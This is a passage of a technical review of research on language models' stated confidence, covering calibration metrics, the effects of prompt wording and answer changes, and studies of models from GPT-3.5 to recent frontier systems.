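By the paper's count, between 40% and 98% of the reviews were affected, even where average confidence hardly changed. With the multi-step method, 83% of Llama's reviews were affected but average confidence rose by one point, probably because many of the changes cancelled out.

### Edits chosen to lower confidence

Obadinma and Zhu then searched for edits that would lower confidence. One version deletes each word of the question in turn and measures how much stated confidence changes, which is leave-one-out influence applied to confidence. It then tries synonyms, starting with the most influential word, and keeps those that lower confidence. Other versions use typos, or a random mixture of synonyms, swaps and deletions. The search rejects an edit if the embedding similarity to the original falls below 0.8, a weak check that the meaning has survived. It stops as soon as the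 answer changes.

The table shows the synonym results, averaged over the two models and three sets of questions (medical exams, common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that need several facts).

| Method | Average fall in confidence | Questions with lower confidence | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.5 points | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Step by step | 2.0 points | 12% | 12% | 29% |
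| Multi-step | 11.7 points | 53% | 28% | 47% |
| Averaging | 5.9 points | 43% | 39% | 44% |

Across all four methods, confidence fell by an average of 5.8 points with synonyms and 7.6 with the random mixture, compared with under 3 for the ordinary edits to movie reviews. These averages come from a minority of questions. The synonym search lowered confidence on 29% of questions, by an average of 18.5 points.

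The figure for the direct method depends heavily on one combination of model and question set. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama's confidence fell by 17 points from an average of only 43. In the other five combinations, the average fall was 0.9 points.

The multi-step method is more sensitive partly because it takes the geometric mean of the numbers from all the steps, and one low number pulls down a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. For example, three steps at 90 and one at 30 have a geometric mean of 68 and an ordinary average of 75. The method also produces more numbers that an edit can change.

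In their introduction, Obadinma and Zhu report answer changes in up to 100% of the questions a model had answered correctly. One of these results comes from Llama's step-by-step replies about common misconceptions. The percentages for this result are all multiples of one seventh, and they fit only seven right answers out of 200. Guessing among four options would give about 50 right answers. Probably the model could answer more questions correctly but failed to give answers that the scoring program could read. The program treats an unreadable reply as "none of the above", so some of the recorded answer changes may be changes in format.

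### Worst-case and average sensitivity

A search for the most damaging edit finds the largest fall in confidence, which can be much bigger than the typical fall. Suppose there are nine one-word edits to the river question. Six leave average confidence at 88, two lower it to 87 and one lowers it to 78. The average fall across the nine edits is 1.3 points, but a search for the worst edit would find the 10-point fall. The average fall is the better guide for a developer whose users happen to word their questions differently. The largest fall matters if someone is trying to make the stated confidence misleading, or if a single misleading figure would do serious harm.

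Searching for the edit that lowers confidence most also picks up random variation. The averaging method samples its replies at a temperature of 0.7, so its confidence varies between runs of the same prompt. In the river example, the average of three replies has a standard deviation of 6/√3, or about 3.5 points. The lowest of ten such averages will typically be about 5 points below the true mean, so an experimenter who tried ten edits that had no effect and kept the lowest result would report a fall from 88 to about 83. The synonym search lowered confidence by 5.9 points with the averaging method, and chance could explain much of that. To find out how much, the researchers could have run the unedited question as many times as the search ran edited ones and taken the lowest result. The other three methods used a temperature of 0, where this problem is much smaller.

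Edits to the instructions lowered stated confidence more than edits to the question did. For the direct and step-by-step methods, the synonym search lowered confidence by an average of 2.8 points when it changed the question, 4.5 when it changed the worked example and 5.9 when it changed the system prompt, which explains how to give an answer and a confidence. With the random mixture, the falls were 4.7, 9.0 and 11.2 points, in the same order. However, system prompts are longer, and the synonym search needed about 56 attempts per success on them, compared with about 11 on questions, which gave it more chances to find a low confidence.

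Here too, changed answers could account for the whole fall in average confidence, and the largest changes did occur on questions where the answer changed. Obadinma and Zhu therefore also tested a version of the search that aimed only to lower confidence. They found that how far confidence could be lowered did not depend strongly on whether the answer changed. This suggests that wording has some direct effect on stated confidence. A fixed-answer design would also test this.

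Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the question in order of importance and recorded the model's answer and confidence after each deletion. Answers changed more often as the question lost more words, but average confidence fluctuated without a clear trend and stayed within 15 points of its starting value, even with most of the question gone. The answer options remained in the prompt, so the model could still pick the most plausible one, but a well-calibrated model would be far less confident with so little of the question left.

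Changing the models' intermediate confidences to random numbers also had little effect on their final confidence. When the researchers did this in half of the steps of a multi-step reply and asked the model to finish, its final confidence fell by 10–20 points at most. Hiding those numbers instead lowered it more, by 30–40 points in the most extreme cases.

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B are old and weak by current standards, but Obadinma and Zhu repeated part of the work on two stronger models, both from 2024. The random mixture of edits lowered average confidence by 4.7 points for Llama 3 70B and 6.6 points for GPT-4o, so greater capability gave little protection. The edits also changed about a quarter of the two models' correct answers. Newer models that reason at length may behave differently.

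### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

A small change in confidence can be good or bad, depending on whether and how the answer changed. Xia and colleagues therefore measure three properties separately, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Robustness* concerns different prompts that lead to the same answer. For question $i$, let $T_i$ be the set of prompts whose answers mean the same as the answer to a default prompt, and let $c_{i,t}$ be the confidence with prompt $t$. Over $N$ questions,

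$$\text{Robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SD}\bigl(\{c_{i,t} : t \in T_i\}\bigr)$$

where SD is the standard deviation.

*Stability* concerns repeated answers to one prompt. The researchers sample ten answers and sort them into groups with the same meaning. If $A_i$ is the largest group and $c(a)$ is the confidence in answer $a$,

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{SD}\bigl(\{c(a) : a \in A_i\}\bigr)$$

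*Sensitivity* compares the largest group with the smallest, $B_i$. Let $\Delta$ be the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from another. Then

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\Delta(A_i, B_i) - \Delta(A_i, A_i)\bigr|$$

The second term subtracts the variation within the largest group, so that a confidence score that simply jumps around earns less credit.

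Suppose the model answers the river prompt ten times. It answers "Danube" eight times, four with a confidence of 0.90 and four with 0.80, and "Dnieper" twice, both with 0.70. The standard deviation within the "Danube" group is 0.05, so stability is 0.95. The average difference between a "Danube" and a "Dnieper" confidence is 0.15, and the average difference within the "Danube" group is 0.05, so sensitivity is 0.10. If the model stated 0.85 for "Dnieper", both averages would be 0.05 and sensitivity would be zero.

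All three measures can be calculated without knowing which answers are right. This helps when correctness is hard to judge, but it limits what sensitivity can show. The formula doesn't account for the direction of the change in confidence, so a model that stated 0.70 for "Danube" and 0.90 for "Dnieper" could score as well as one that did the reverse.

Robustness and stability scores can also look better than they are. The lowest possible score is 0.5, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. A score of 0.90 means that confidence typically varied by 10 percentage points when it should not have varied at all.

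### A score that ignores the answer

Xia and colleagues simulate a score that depends only on a question's difficulty, which shows why ECE and AUROC are not enough. Each question has a difficulty $d$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each of its ten answers has probability $1 - d$ of being right. The score assigns $1 - d$ to all ten answers, whatever they are.

This score is well calibrated by construction. Of all the answers that receive 0.7, about 70% are right, and the simulated ECE was 0.01.

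The score also ranks answers well, because right answers come mostly from easy questions. Write $p$ for $1 - d$. Among right answers, the density of $p$ is $2p$, since a question contributes right answers in proportion to $p$. Among wrong answers it is $2(1 - p)$, and the share of wrong answers below a given $p$ is $2p - p^2$. The chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one is therefore

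$$\int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{4}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{6}$$

or 0.83, the AUROC in the simulation. Many published methods do worse, although this score can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

| Simulated score | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which answers are right | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Depends only on difficulty | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
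| Always 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random 0 or 1, with 1 likelier on easy questions | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Sensitivity reveals that the score in the second row does not use the answer. It has to be read together with stability, because the random score in the last row does not use the answer either and still reaches a sensitivity of 0.18.

### Results for ten confidence methods

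Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models, using four sets of short factual questions. The models whose size is known range from 7 to 123 billion parameters. They tested GPT-4o with only five methods, because the others need access to the model's internals. The table shows results for five of the ten methods on PopQA, the question set on which the models were least accurate. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether its answer is true. SAPLMA and P(IK) are small classifiers trained on the model's hidden states, SAPLMA at the end of the answer and P(IK) at the end of the question.

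| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

P(IK) is a real counterpart of the simulated difficulty-based score. The model produces it before answering, and its AUROC of 0.82 is almost the same as in the simulation.

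Stated confidence was among the most robust and stable methods, but among the less sensitive. Its robustness is less impressive than it looks because models tend to repeat a few high numbers, and a model that stated 95 every time would be perfectly robust and stable. Across all the results, stability and sensitivity had a strong negative rank correlation (−0.80), so methods whose confidence responded to a different answer usually also varied between equivalent answers.

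A confidence measure can respond to a change in the answer without responding to whether the answer is wrong. Xia and colleagues split the comparisons by whether the two groups of answers were equally correct. The sensitivity of stated confidence was 0.084 when both groups were right or both were wrong, and 0.089 when only one was right. For P(True), sensitivity rose from 0.231 to 0.347.

Larger models did slightly better on all three measures, but the trend varied between methods and model families.

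### Editing the answer request or the confidence request

Xia and colleagues also compared edits to two parts of the prompt. When they changed the request for an answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", the robustness of stated confidence was 0.986, averaged over the four sets of questions. Robustness fell to 0.913 when they changed the request for confidence.

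Subtracting each score from 1 gives the typical variation, which was 1.4 points for edits to the answer request and 8.7 points, about six times as much, for edits to the confidence request. A standard deviation of 8.7 points implies that the highest and lowest confidence numbers for a question were at least 17 points apart on average.

The first result leaves out every wording that changed the answer. On PopQA, 64% of the ten prompts, including the default itself, led to the default answer, so about 40% of the alternative wordings led to a different one. On TriviaQA, the set with the fewest changes, about 14% of the alternative wordings did. The score of 0.986 therefore shows that confidence is steady when the answer stays the same, but it doesn't measure whether confidence falls when a rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one.

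The second result is closer to a fixed-answer test, but most of its edits changed more than one word. The seven requests asked for confidence in different formats, including a number from 0 to 1, from 0 to 10 or from 0% to 100%, a phrase from a list of 13 such as "highly likely", and a multiple-choice answer from the same list. Each phrase is converted to a fixed number, and the highest, "almost certain", counts as 0.95. No phrase can match a stated confidence of 1.0, so part of the variation comes from the conversion.

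Only two of the seven requests replaced the key word "probability", one with "confidence" and the other with "certainty". The "certainty" request also used a scale of 0 to 10, although the accompanying description gives the scale as 0 to 1. Unless this is a misprint, the effect of the word can't be separated from the effect of the scale. Confidence scores correlated more closely across different scales and key words than between numbers and phrases, and models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble with the multiple-choice format. Changing one word of the confidence request therefore probably moves the number by less than the 8.7 points suggest.

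### Words that express certainty or doubt

Words in a prompt that are themselves about confidence can have much larger effects. Obadinma and Zhu added short statements, such as "I'm 25% confident", to the user's question. The table shows the average confidence the models then stated.

| Addition to the question | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, step by step | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, step by step |
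|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 92 | 87 | 89 |
| "I'm 0% confident" | 69 | 94 | 22 | 89 |
| "I'm 25% confident" | 32 | 73 | 33 | 83 |
| "I'm 50% confident" | 53 | 77 | 52 | 73 |
| "I'm 75% confident" | 75 | 80 | 75 | 77 |
| "I'm 100% confident" | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 |

With the direct method, the models mostly repeated the number in the prompt. GPT-3.5's average stated confidence fell by 62 points after "I'm 25% confident", compared with less than one point after the synonym search. The added statement changed only 3–8% of its right answers, depending on the number. In the river example, by contrast, the answers changed while the confidence stayed the same.

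The model is more likely copying the user's number than reassessing the question. It is unclear who "I" refers to, and a model might reasonably take the statement as an example of how to reply. Obadinma and Zhu describe the added phrases as commands to change the level of confidence. The effect was weaker when the model wrote out its reasoning first, perhaps because this put more text between the user's number and its own. An experimenter could test for copying by adding doubt without a number ("I'm not sure about this one") or a number that has nothing to do with confidence.

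Such words need to stay the same across versions of the river question. If only one version includes "I'm fairly sure this is easy", a difference in stated confidence may come from that phrase rather than from "lengthier".

### Asking the model to think again

Another way to probe a model's confidence is to ask it to reconsider and see whether it keeps its answer. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2, which are now mainly of historical interest. They used three follow-up prompts. The simple prompt was "Please think again carefully". The neutral prompt first explained that the questioners always ask for answers to be double-checked. The third prompt used the neutral wording after the model had stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

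The table shows how often each model changed its answer to 187 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect.

| Model | Simple | Neutral | Neutral, after stating confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61% | 50% | 33% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 87% | 71% | 1% |

All the tests ran at temperature 0, where only about 1% of answers differed between runs, so random variation can't explain most of these differences. Pawitan and Holmes suggest that a bare request to think again may imply that the questioner wants a different answer. Changes nearly disappear in Mistral's last column for a similar reason. Once the model has written a high number, keeping the answer is the consistent way to continue.

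Whether a model changes its answer is therefore a poor measure of its doubt, though it was somewhat informative. When GPT-4 Turbo kept its answer after the simple request, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 70% for its first answers overall. The measure failed for Mistral, which changed 98% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong ones on 250 questions about whether an argument is valid. Because each question had only two options, this reversed nearly every answer, and accuracy fell from 68% to 33%.

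On the same 250 questions, GPT-4 Turbo stated a confidence of 100 every time, but it changed 88% of its answers when asked to think again in a separate session.

Asking for betting odds instead of a confidence score also gave inconsistent results. On the questions about cause and effect, GPT-4o stated a confidence of 95 or more for 40% of its answers. When Pawitan and Holmes asked for fair odds that its answer was correct, it offered even odds, equivalent to a confidence of 50, for 55% of them. With a shorter request, it offered even odds for 81%, but then kept 96% of its answers when asked to reconsider. The researchers think GPT-4o misunderstood the request for odds, in which case the odds reflect the wording and are a poor measure of its doubt.

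Versions of the same model family also differed in how often they changed their answers, and newer versions were not consistently more or less likely to do so. GPT-4 from March 2023 changed 83% of its answers about the validity of arguments, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. An earlier version of Mistral mostly kept its answers, but a later one reversed almost all of them. Overall accuracy was similar in each pair, so neither a model's accuracy nor its predecessor's behaviour reliably predicts how it will respond to being asked again.

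## Testing whether stated confidence tracks correctness or wording

In several of the experiments above, stated confidence barely moved when an edit turned right answers into wrong ones, but it followed a number the user had put in the prompt. This suggests that stated confidence depends more on wording than on correctness. Yet it usually ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than chance would, so it must carry some information about correctness or something related to it. Experimenters have to change correctness and wording one at a time to separate their effects.

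### What each hypothesis predicts

A model's stated confidence may track how likely its answer is to be right, or it may depend on the form of the text, such as the spelling of the answer, the phrasing of the question, or the numbers people tend to write in similar places.

The clearest test is to supply the answer, so that the model gives only its confidence in it. The table starts from the original river question, with "Danube" as the supplied answer, and changes one thing at a time.

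| Change | If confidence tracks correctness | If confidence tracks wording |
|---|---|---|
| Answer becomes "Dnieper" | Large fall | Little change, as both are ordinary river names |
| Answer becomes "Donau" | No change | Change |
| "longer" becomes "lengthier" | No change | Change |
| "longer" becomes "shorter", answer still "Danube" | Large fall | No more change than with "lengthier" |

A single comparison can mislead. If confidence falls when "Dnieper" replaces "Danube", the model may have detected the error, or it may simply give lower numbers to the rarer name. Asking both questions with both answers separates the two effects, as in these invented averages:

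| Question | "Danube" | "Dnieper" |
|---|---|---|
| Which river is longer? | 88 | 70 |
| Which river is shorter? | 76 | 78 |

Average confidence is 83 for the right answers ("Danube" in the first row and "Dnieper" in the second) and 73 for the wrong ones, so correctness adds 10 points. Across the two questions, confidence averages 82 for "Danube" and 74 for "Dnieper", so the name "Danube" adds 8 points. An experimenter who used only the first row would have attributed the whole 18-point difference to correctness.

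Real models may show both effects, so the test should measure how large each one is. It should also average over many questions, because under the correctness hypothesis confidence can stay high for some wrong answers. For example, a model that has learned a false length for the Dnieper can't detect the error.

A third possibility is that confidence tracks the difficulty of the question. If so, confidence should barely change in any row of the first table, because comparing the two rivers is about equally hard each time.

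### The early disagreement

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 70B on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. They concluded that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-4. For the last column, GPT-4 gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the one it rated most probable.

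| Questions | Model's probability | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

The "model's probability" here is the share of ten runs on the same question that gave the most common answer. Tian and colleagues used this measure because most of the models didn't reveal token probabilities, so they were comparing stated confidence with agreement between runs. Later papers often incorrectly describe the measure as a token probability.

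*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence only weakly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.63 across eight question sets. The four other models did worse. In the distributions the paper plotted, most of the stated confidences were multiples of five between 80 and 100. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about the maths problems in GSM8K, it got 93.6% right and stated 100 every time. Its calibration error (ECE) was low, at 0.064, but its confidence could not help identify errors because it was the same for every answer.

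Xiong and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating the way people write about confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026), a position paper that argues for a different class of model, goes further and claims that a language model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The paper argues for this claim but does not test it. Even a model that only imitates people could learn something about correctness, because people tend to sound surer about things they know.

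When Xiong and colleagues used agreement among five answers from GPT-3.5 in place of stated confidence, the average AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.73. Both papers made much the same comparison but got different results, mostly because they used different prompts, questions and measures. The table shows Xiong and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 on five question sets. The last column leaves out GSM8K.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | AUROC without GSM8K |
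|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence with several guesses | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The second row uses the prompt that worked well for Tian and colleagues. With that prompt, stated confidence was as well calibrated as agreement. Agreement's advantage in ranking came almost entirely from the maths problems, where its AUROC was 0.93. Tian and colleagues used no maths problems, and their main result was about calibration. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because each prompt also changed the answers. The models are also obsolete, so the figures are mainly useful for explaining why early papers reached opposite conclusions.

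### Rating answers that the model did not choose

Kim and Kang ran a test similar to the one in the first table. They used five open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B), none of which reasoned before answering. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects of MMLU, which gave 20 combinations of model and question set, with 734 to 1,155 questions in each.

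The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was correct. The researchers filled in the guess without telling the model where it came from, and let the model write only the probability. Supplying a model's own earlier answer changed its average confidence by at most 0.022, so the procedure itself had little effect.

They then compared different answers to the same question. The middle column gives the equivalent for the river question.

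| Comparison | River equivalent | Average difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard form of the right answer minus an alias | "Danube" minus "Donau" | 0.114 |
| Standard form minus another model's wrong answer | "Danube" minus "Dnieper" | 0.056 |
| Standard form minus the model's own wrong answer | The same, after the model itself chose "Dnieper" | −0.008 |

Changing the form of a right answer therefore shifted confidence about twice as much as replacing it with a plausible wrong one. The first comparison uses only TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, while the others use all four sets. On TriviaQA alone, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was 0.074, smaller than the effect of the alias. When the researchers used the alias as the right answer, the wrong answer received 0.019 more confidence than the alias.

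The averages don't show how often the model failed to give the right answer more confidence than the plausible wrong one. It gave the right answer more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, as AUROC does, gives 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

These results favour the wording hypothesis, but less decisively than they first appear to. An alias can be an obscure name, and a model that doesn't recognise it has a reason to doubt it. When the models had answered correctly, they gave almost the same confidence to their own wording and to a differently written standard form (a difference of 0.005), so new wording alone does not always matter. The models' own correct answers matched the standard form in 77% of cases and the alias in only 18%, so confidence may depend on how readily the model would have written the answer itself. On questions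 they got wrong, the models also gave their own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The alias effect varied widely, from 0.030 for Llama 3 8B to 0.225 for Qwen3.5 9B.

The comparison with wrong answers also relied on hard questions, because it needed ones that another model had answered incorrectly. The tested models answered only 24% of these correctly, compared with 77% of the remaining questions. A model that can't answer a question correctly can't be expected to reject a plausible alternative.

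Confidence also depended on the content of the answer. For questions without a plausible wrong answer, Kim and Kang supplied the answer to a different question, much like answering the river question with "Mozart". Average confidence in these answers was 0.183, compared with 0.761 for plausible wrong answers. The two averages come from different questions, so the gap does not measure the effect exactly, but it is far too large to be due to sampling chance. The models' confidence evidently reflected whether an answer was of the right kind, but among answers of the right kind, it distinguished true from false only weakly.

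### Why comparisons with token probability disagree

The same study helps explain why papers reach different conclusions about whether stated confidence is better than token probability. The table shows how the average AUROC of token probability over the 20 combinations changed with the text before the fixed answers.

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
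| Token probability after an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 |
| Token probability after the full request for a guess and a probability | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than the first version of token probability but worse than the last. The better measure switched between these two versions in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the confidence intervals showed a clear winner both times. Most of the improvement from the first version to the last came from the instruction to give a short guess. Adding the request for a probability, once the other instructions were in place, changed the AUROC by only −0.002.

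The average ECE of token probability hardly changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because large increases in some combinations offset large decreases in others. Average token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 after the full request. The full request therefore tended to improve calibration where accuracy was high and worsen it where accuracy was low.

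The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller for most of the models when the questions came with lettered options. Kim and Kang didn't test closed models or models that reason before answering.

Their reporting checklist asks researchers to state:

- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer, and that every score and correctness label refers to this same answer
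- the full text before the answer when they measured token probability, and how they combined the tokens
- the rule for marking answers correct
- a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE, with the method and bins used for ECE
- confidence intervals for the difference between two measures, naming a winner only when they exclude zero
- the source and exact spelling of any answer that they supplied to the model

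Marking answers correct only if they matched exactly, instead of accepting close variants, changed the ECE comparison by 0.181 when the token probability came after the bare question. Published studies often don't report such choices. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 studies that compared stated confidence with another measure, and found that the text before the answer was fully specified for only 11.

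A study of single-word changes should measure stated confidence and token probability on the same version of the question. If an experimenter measures stated confidence with "lengthier" in the prompt and token probability with "longer", the difference between the two measures includes the effect of changing the word.

### Evidence that stated confidence carries information

Results for larger models are more favourable. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, showed Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 their own reasoning and asked them several times to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from a medical exam (MedQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and MMLU-Pro.

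The researchers also calculated a score from the reasoning text, based on how close its later part came to each possible answer in embedding space. The last column shows how much AUROC rose when they added stated confidence to this score. The spread is the average standard deviation of repeated ratings of the same question, in percentage points.

| Questions and model | AUROC of stated confidence | Spread of ratings | Gain in AUROC |
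|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Gemini | 0.751 | 6.4 | 0.002 |
| MedQA, Claude | 0.787 | 5.5 | 0.017 |
| GPQA, Gemini | 0.628 | 7.4 | 0.055 |
| GPQA, Claude | 0.580 | 12.7 | 0.006 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemini | 0.633 | 1.1 | 0.016 |
| MMLU-Pro, Claude | 0.738 | 2.1 | 0.112 |

All six AUROC values for stated confidence are above chance. However, the paper defines an answer as correct if the option nearest to the reasoning is correct. That option may differ from the answer the model was rating, which would add some noise to the results.

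Boubnovski Martell and colleagues conclude that stated confidence adds most when repeated ratings agree and the model is already good at the task. Claude's results fit this conclusion, since its ratings were consistent on MMLU-Pro, where the gain was largest, and least consistent on GPQA, where there was almost no gain. But Gemini's ratings on MMLU-Pro were the most consistent of all, and the gain was small. Across the six rows, the rank correlation between the spread of ratings and the gain is only −0.31, which is weak evidence from so few cases.

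A stronger result in the same paper comes from questions for which none of five sampled lines of reasoning had proposed the right answer. Agreement among the samples did poorly at separating these questions from ones the model had got right, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.61. For stated confidence, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.77, so it contained some information about these errors that agreement lacked.

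In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same four base models. All the models had about 32 billion parameters. Across six question sets, the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its ordinary counterpart got 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the higher AUROC (0.72 compared with 0.64). Reasoning sometimes improved calibration much more than ranking. On TriviaQA, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version, but its AUROC was only slightly higher (0.782 compared with 0.769). The ordinary version gave confidence ranges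 around 85% and 95% for more than four-fifths of its answers.

Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of the Qwen-based model's reasoning and asked it again for an answer and a confidence. One edit tested the wording hypothesis directly by removing phrases of doubt, such as "I think" and "maybe", while keeping the rest of the reasoning as close to the original as possible. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

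| Reasoning available to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the discussion of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of direction | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the phrases of doubt made the model overconfident, so the level of confidence depended on wording, but the ranking of answers by confidence improved. Removing the alternatives the model had considered made both the level and the ranking worse. The information about correctness seems to come mainly from whether the model considered competing answers, while phrases such as "maybe" help set the number. Both hypotheses can therefore be right, one about how confidence ranks answers and the other about its level.

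GPT-4.1 made the last two kinds of edit, and it may have been able to answer some of the questions correctly. If it rewrote sound and unsound reasoning differently, that difference could have raised the AUROC. The researchers checked 100 examples of each kind of edit by hand and found that more than 90% met their criteria.

With reasoning, the models still tended to state high confidence, rarely below 55%. Making them reason for longer didn't reliably help.

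### Calibration of frontier models

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields, is one of the few prominent benchmarks that routinely reports calibration. Scale AI, which runs its leaderboard, calculates the error from each model's stated confidence. It uses the root mean square (RMS) version, which *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer science proofs, borrows and writes out as

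$$\mathrm{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}$$

The RMS error squares the gap in each bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. For the twenty river answers in the first section, with gaps of 0.20 and 0.10, the RMS error is 0.158 and the ECE is 0.15.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) reports the error for Gemini 3 Pro before and after a review that corrected faulty items in the exam. The last column is the sum of accuracy and error.

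| Questions | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam, original | 40.4 | 56 | 96 |
| Whole exam, corrected | 48.2 | 49 | 97 |
| Faulty items, original | 19.0 | 74 | 93 |
| Faulty items, corrected | 48.9 | 45 | 94 |

Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from mistakes in the exam's answer key, which caused confident correct answers to be marked wrong. The error on the corrected exam was still very large, at 49.

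The sums put an upper limit on average confidence, because the RMS error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The limit is about 96 on the original exam, and average confidence was probably close to that if the model was overconfident at every level. A model that stated 95 for every answer would have errors of about 55, 47, 76 and 46, nearly the same as in the table. If its accuracy rose to 75%, its error would fall to 20 without any improvement in its judgement. The confidence gaps in the multi-variant audit had the same problem. Falling calibration errors on this exam are weak evidence of better self-knowledge unless a ranking measure improves too.

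Calibration can vary greatly between tasks. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but all the models it tested were overconfident when they predicted dates or yes-or-no outcomes.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence clearly became a better guide to correctness within a few months. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, stated an average confidence of 87.5 and was right 58.3% of the time. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. The best July model stated 12.4 points more when it was right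 than when it was wrong, compared with 7.8 points for the best June model. Even so, many errors must still have come with high confidence.

That result did not carry over to mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra about 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model substantially overestimated its ability to resolve them, but its confidence still helped identify the more promising ones. The paper suggests using this confidence to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict which ones the model will solve.

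*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined errors by models from six labs, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test where the relevant evidence was buried. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 (72%) had a stated confidence above 80. Only 15 (9%) had one below 50, so a user who checked only those answers would have missed the other 91% of the errors. Right answers may have had confidence above 80 even more often, so the 72% alone doesn't show how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

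### Difficulty and the correctness of an answer

A model's confidence can rank answers well across a benchmark because it is lower on harder questions, even if the model can't evaluate its own answers. The simulated score in the previous section depended only on difficulty, and its AUROC was higher than Gemini's on MedQA. Such confidence helps a user choose which questions to check, but not choose between answers to the same question.

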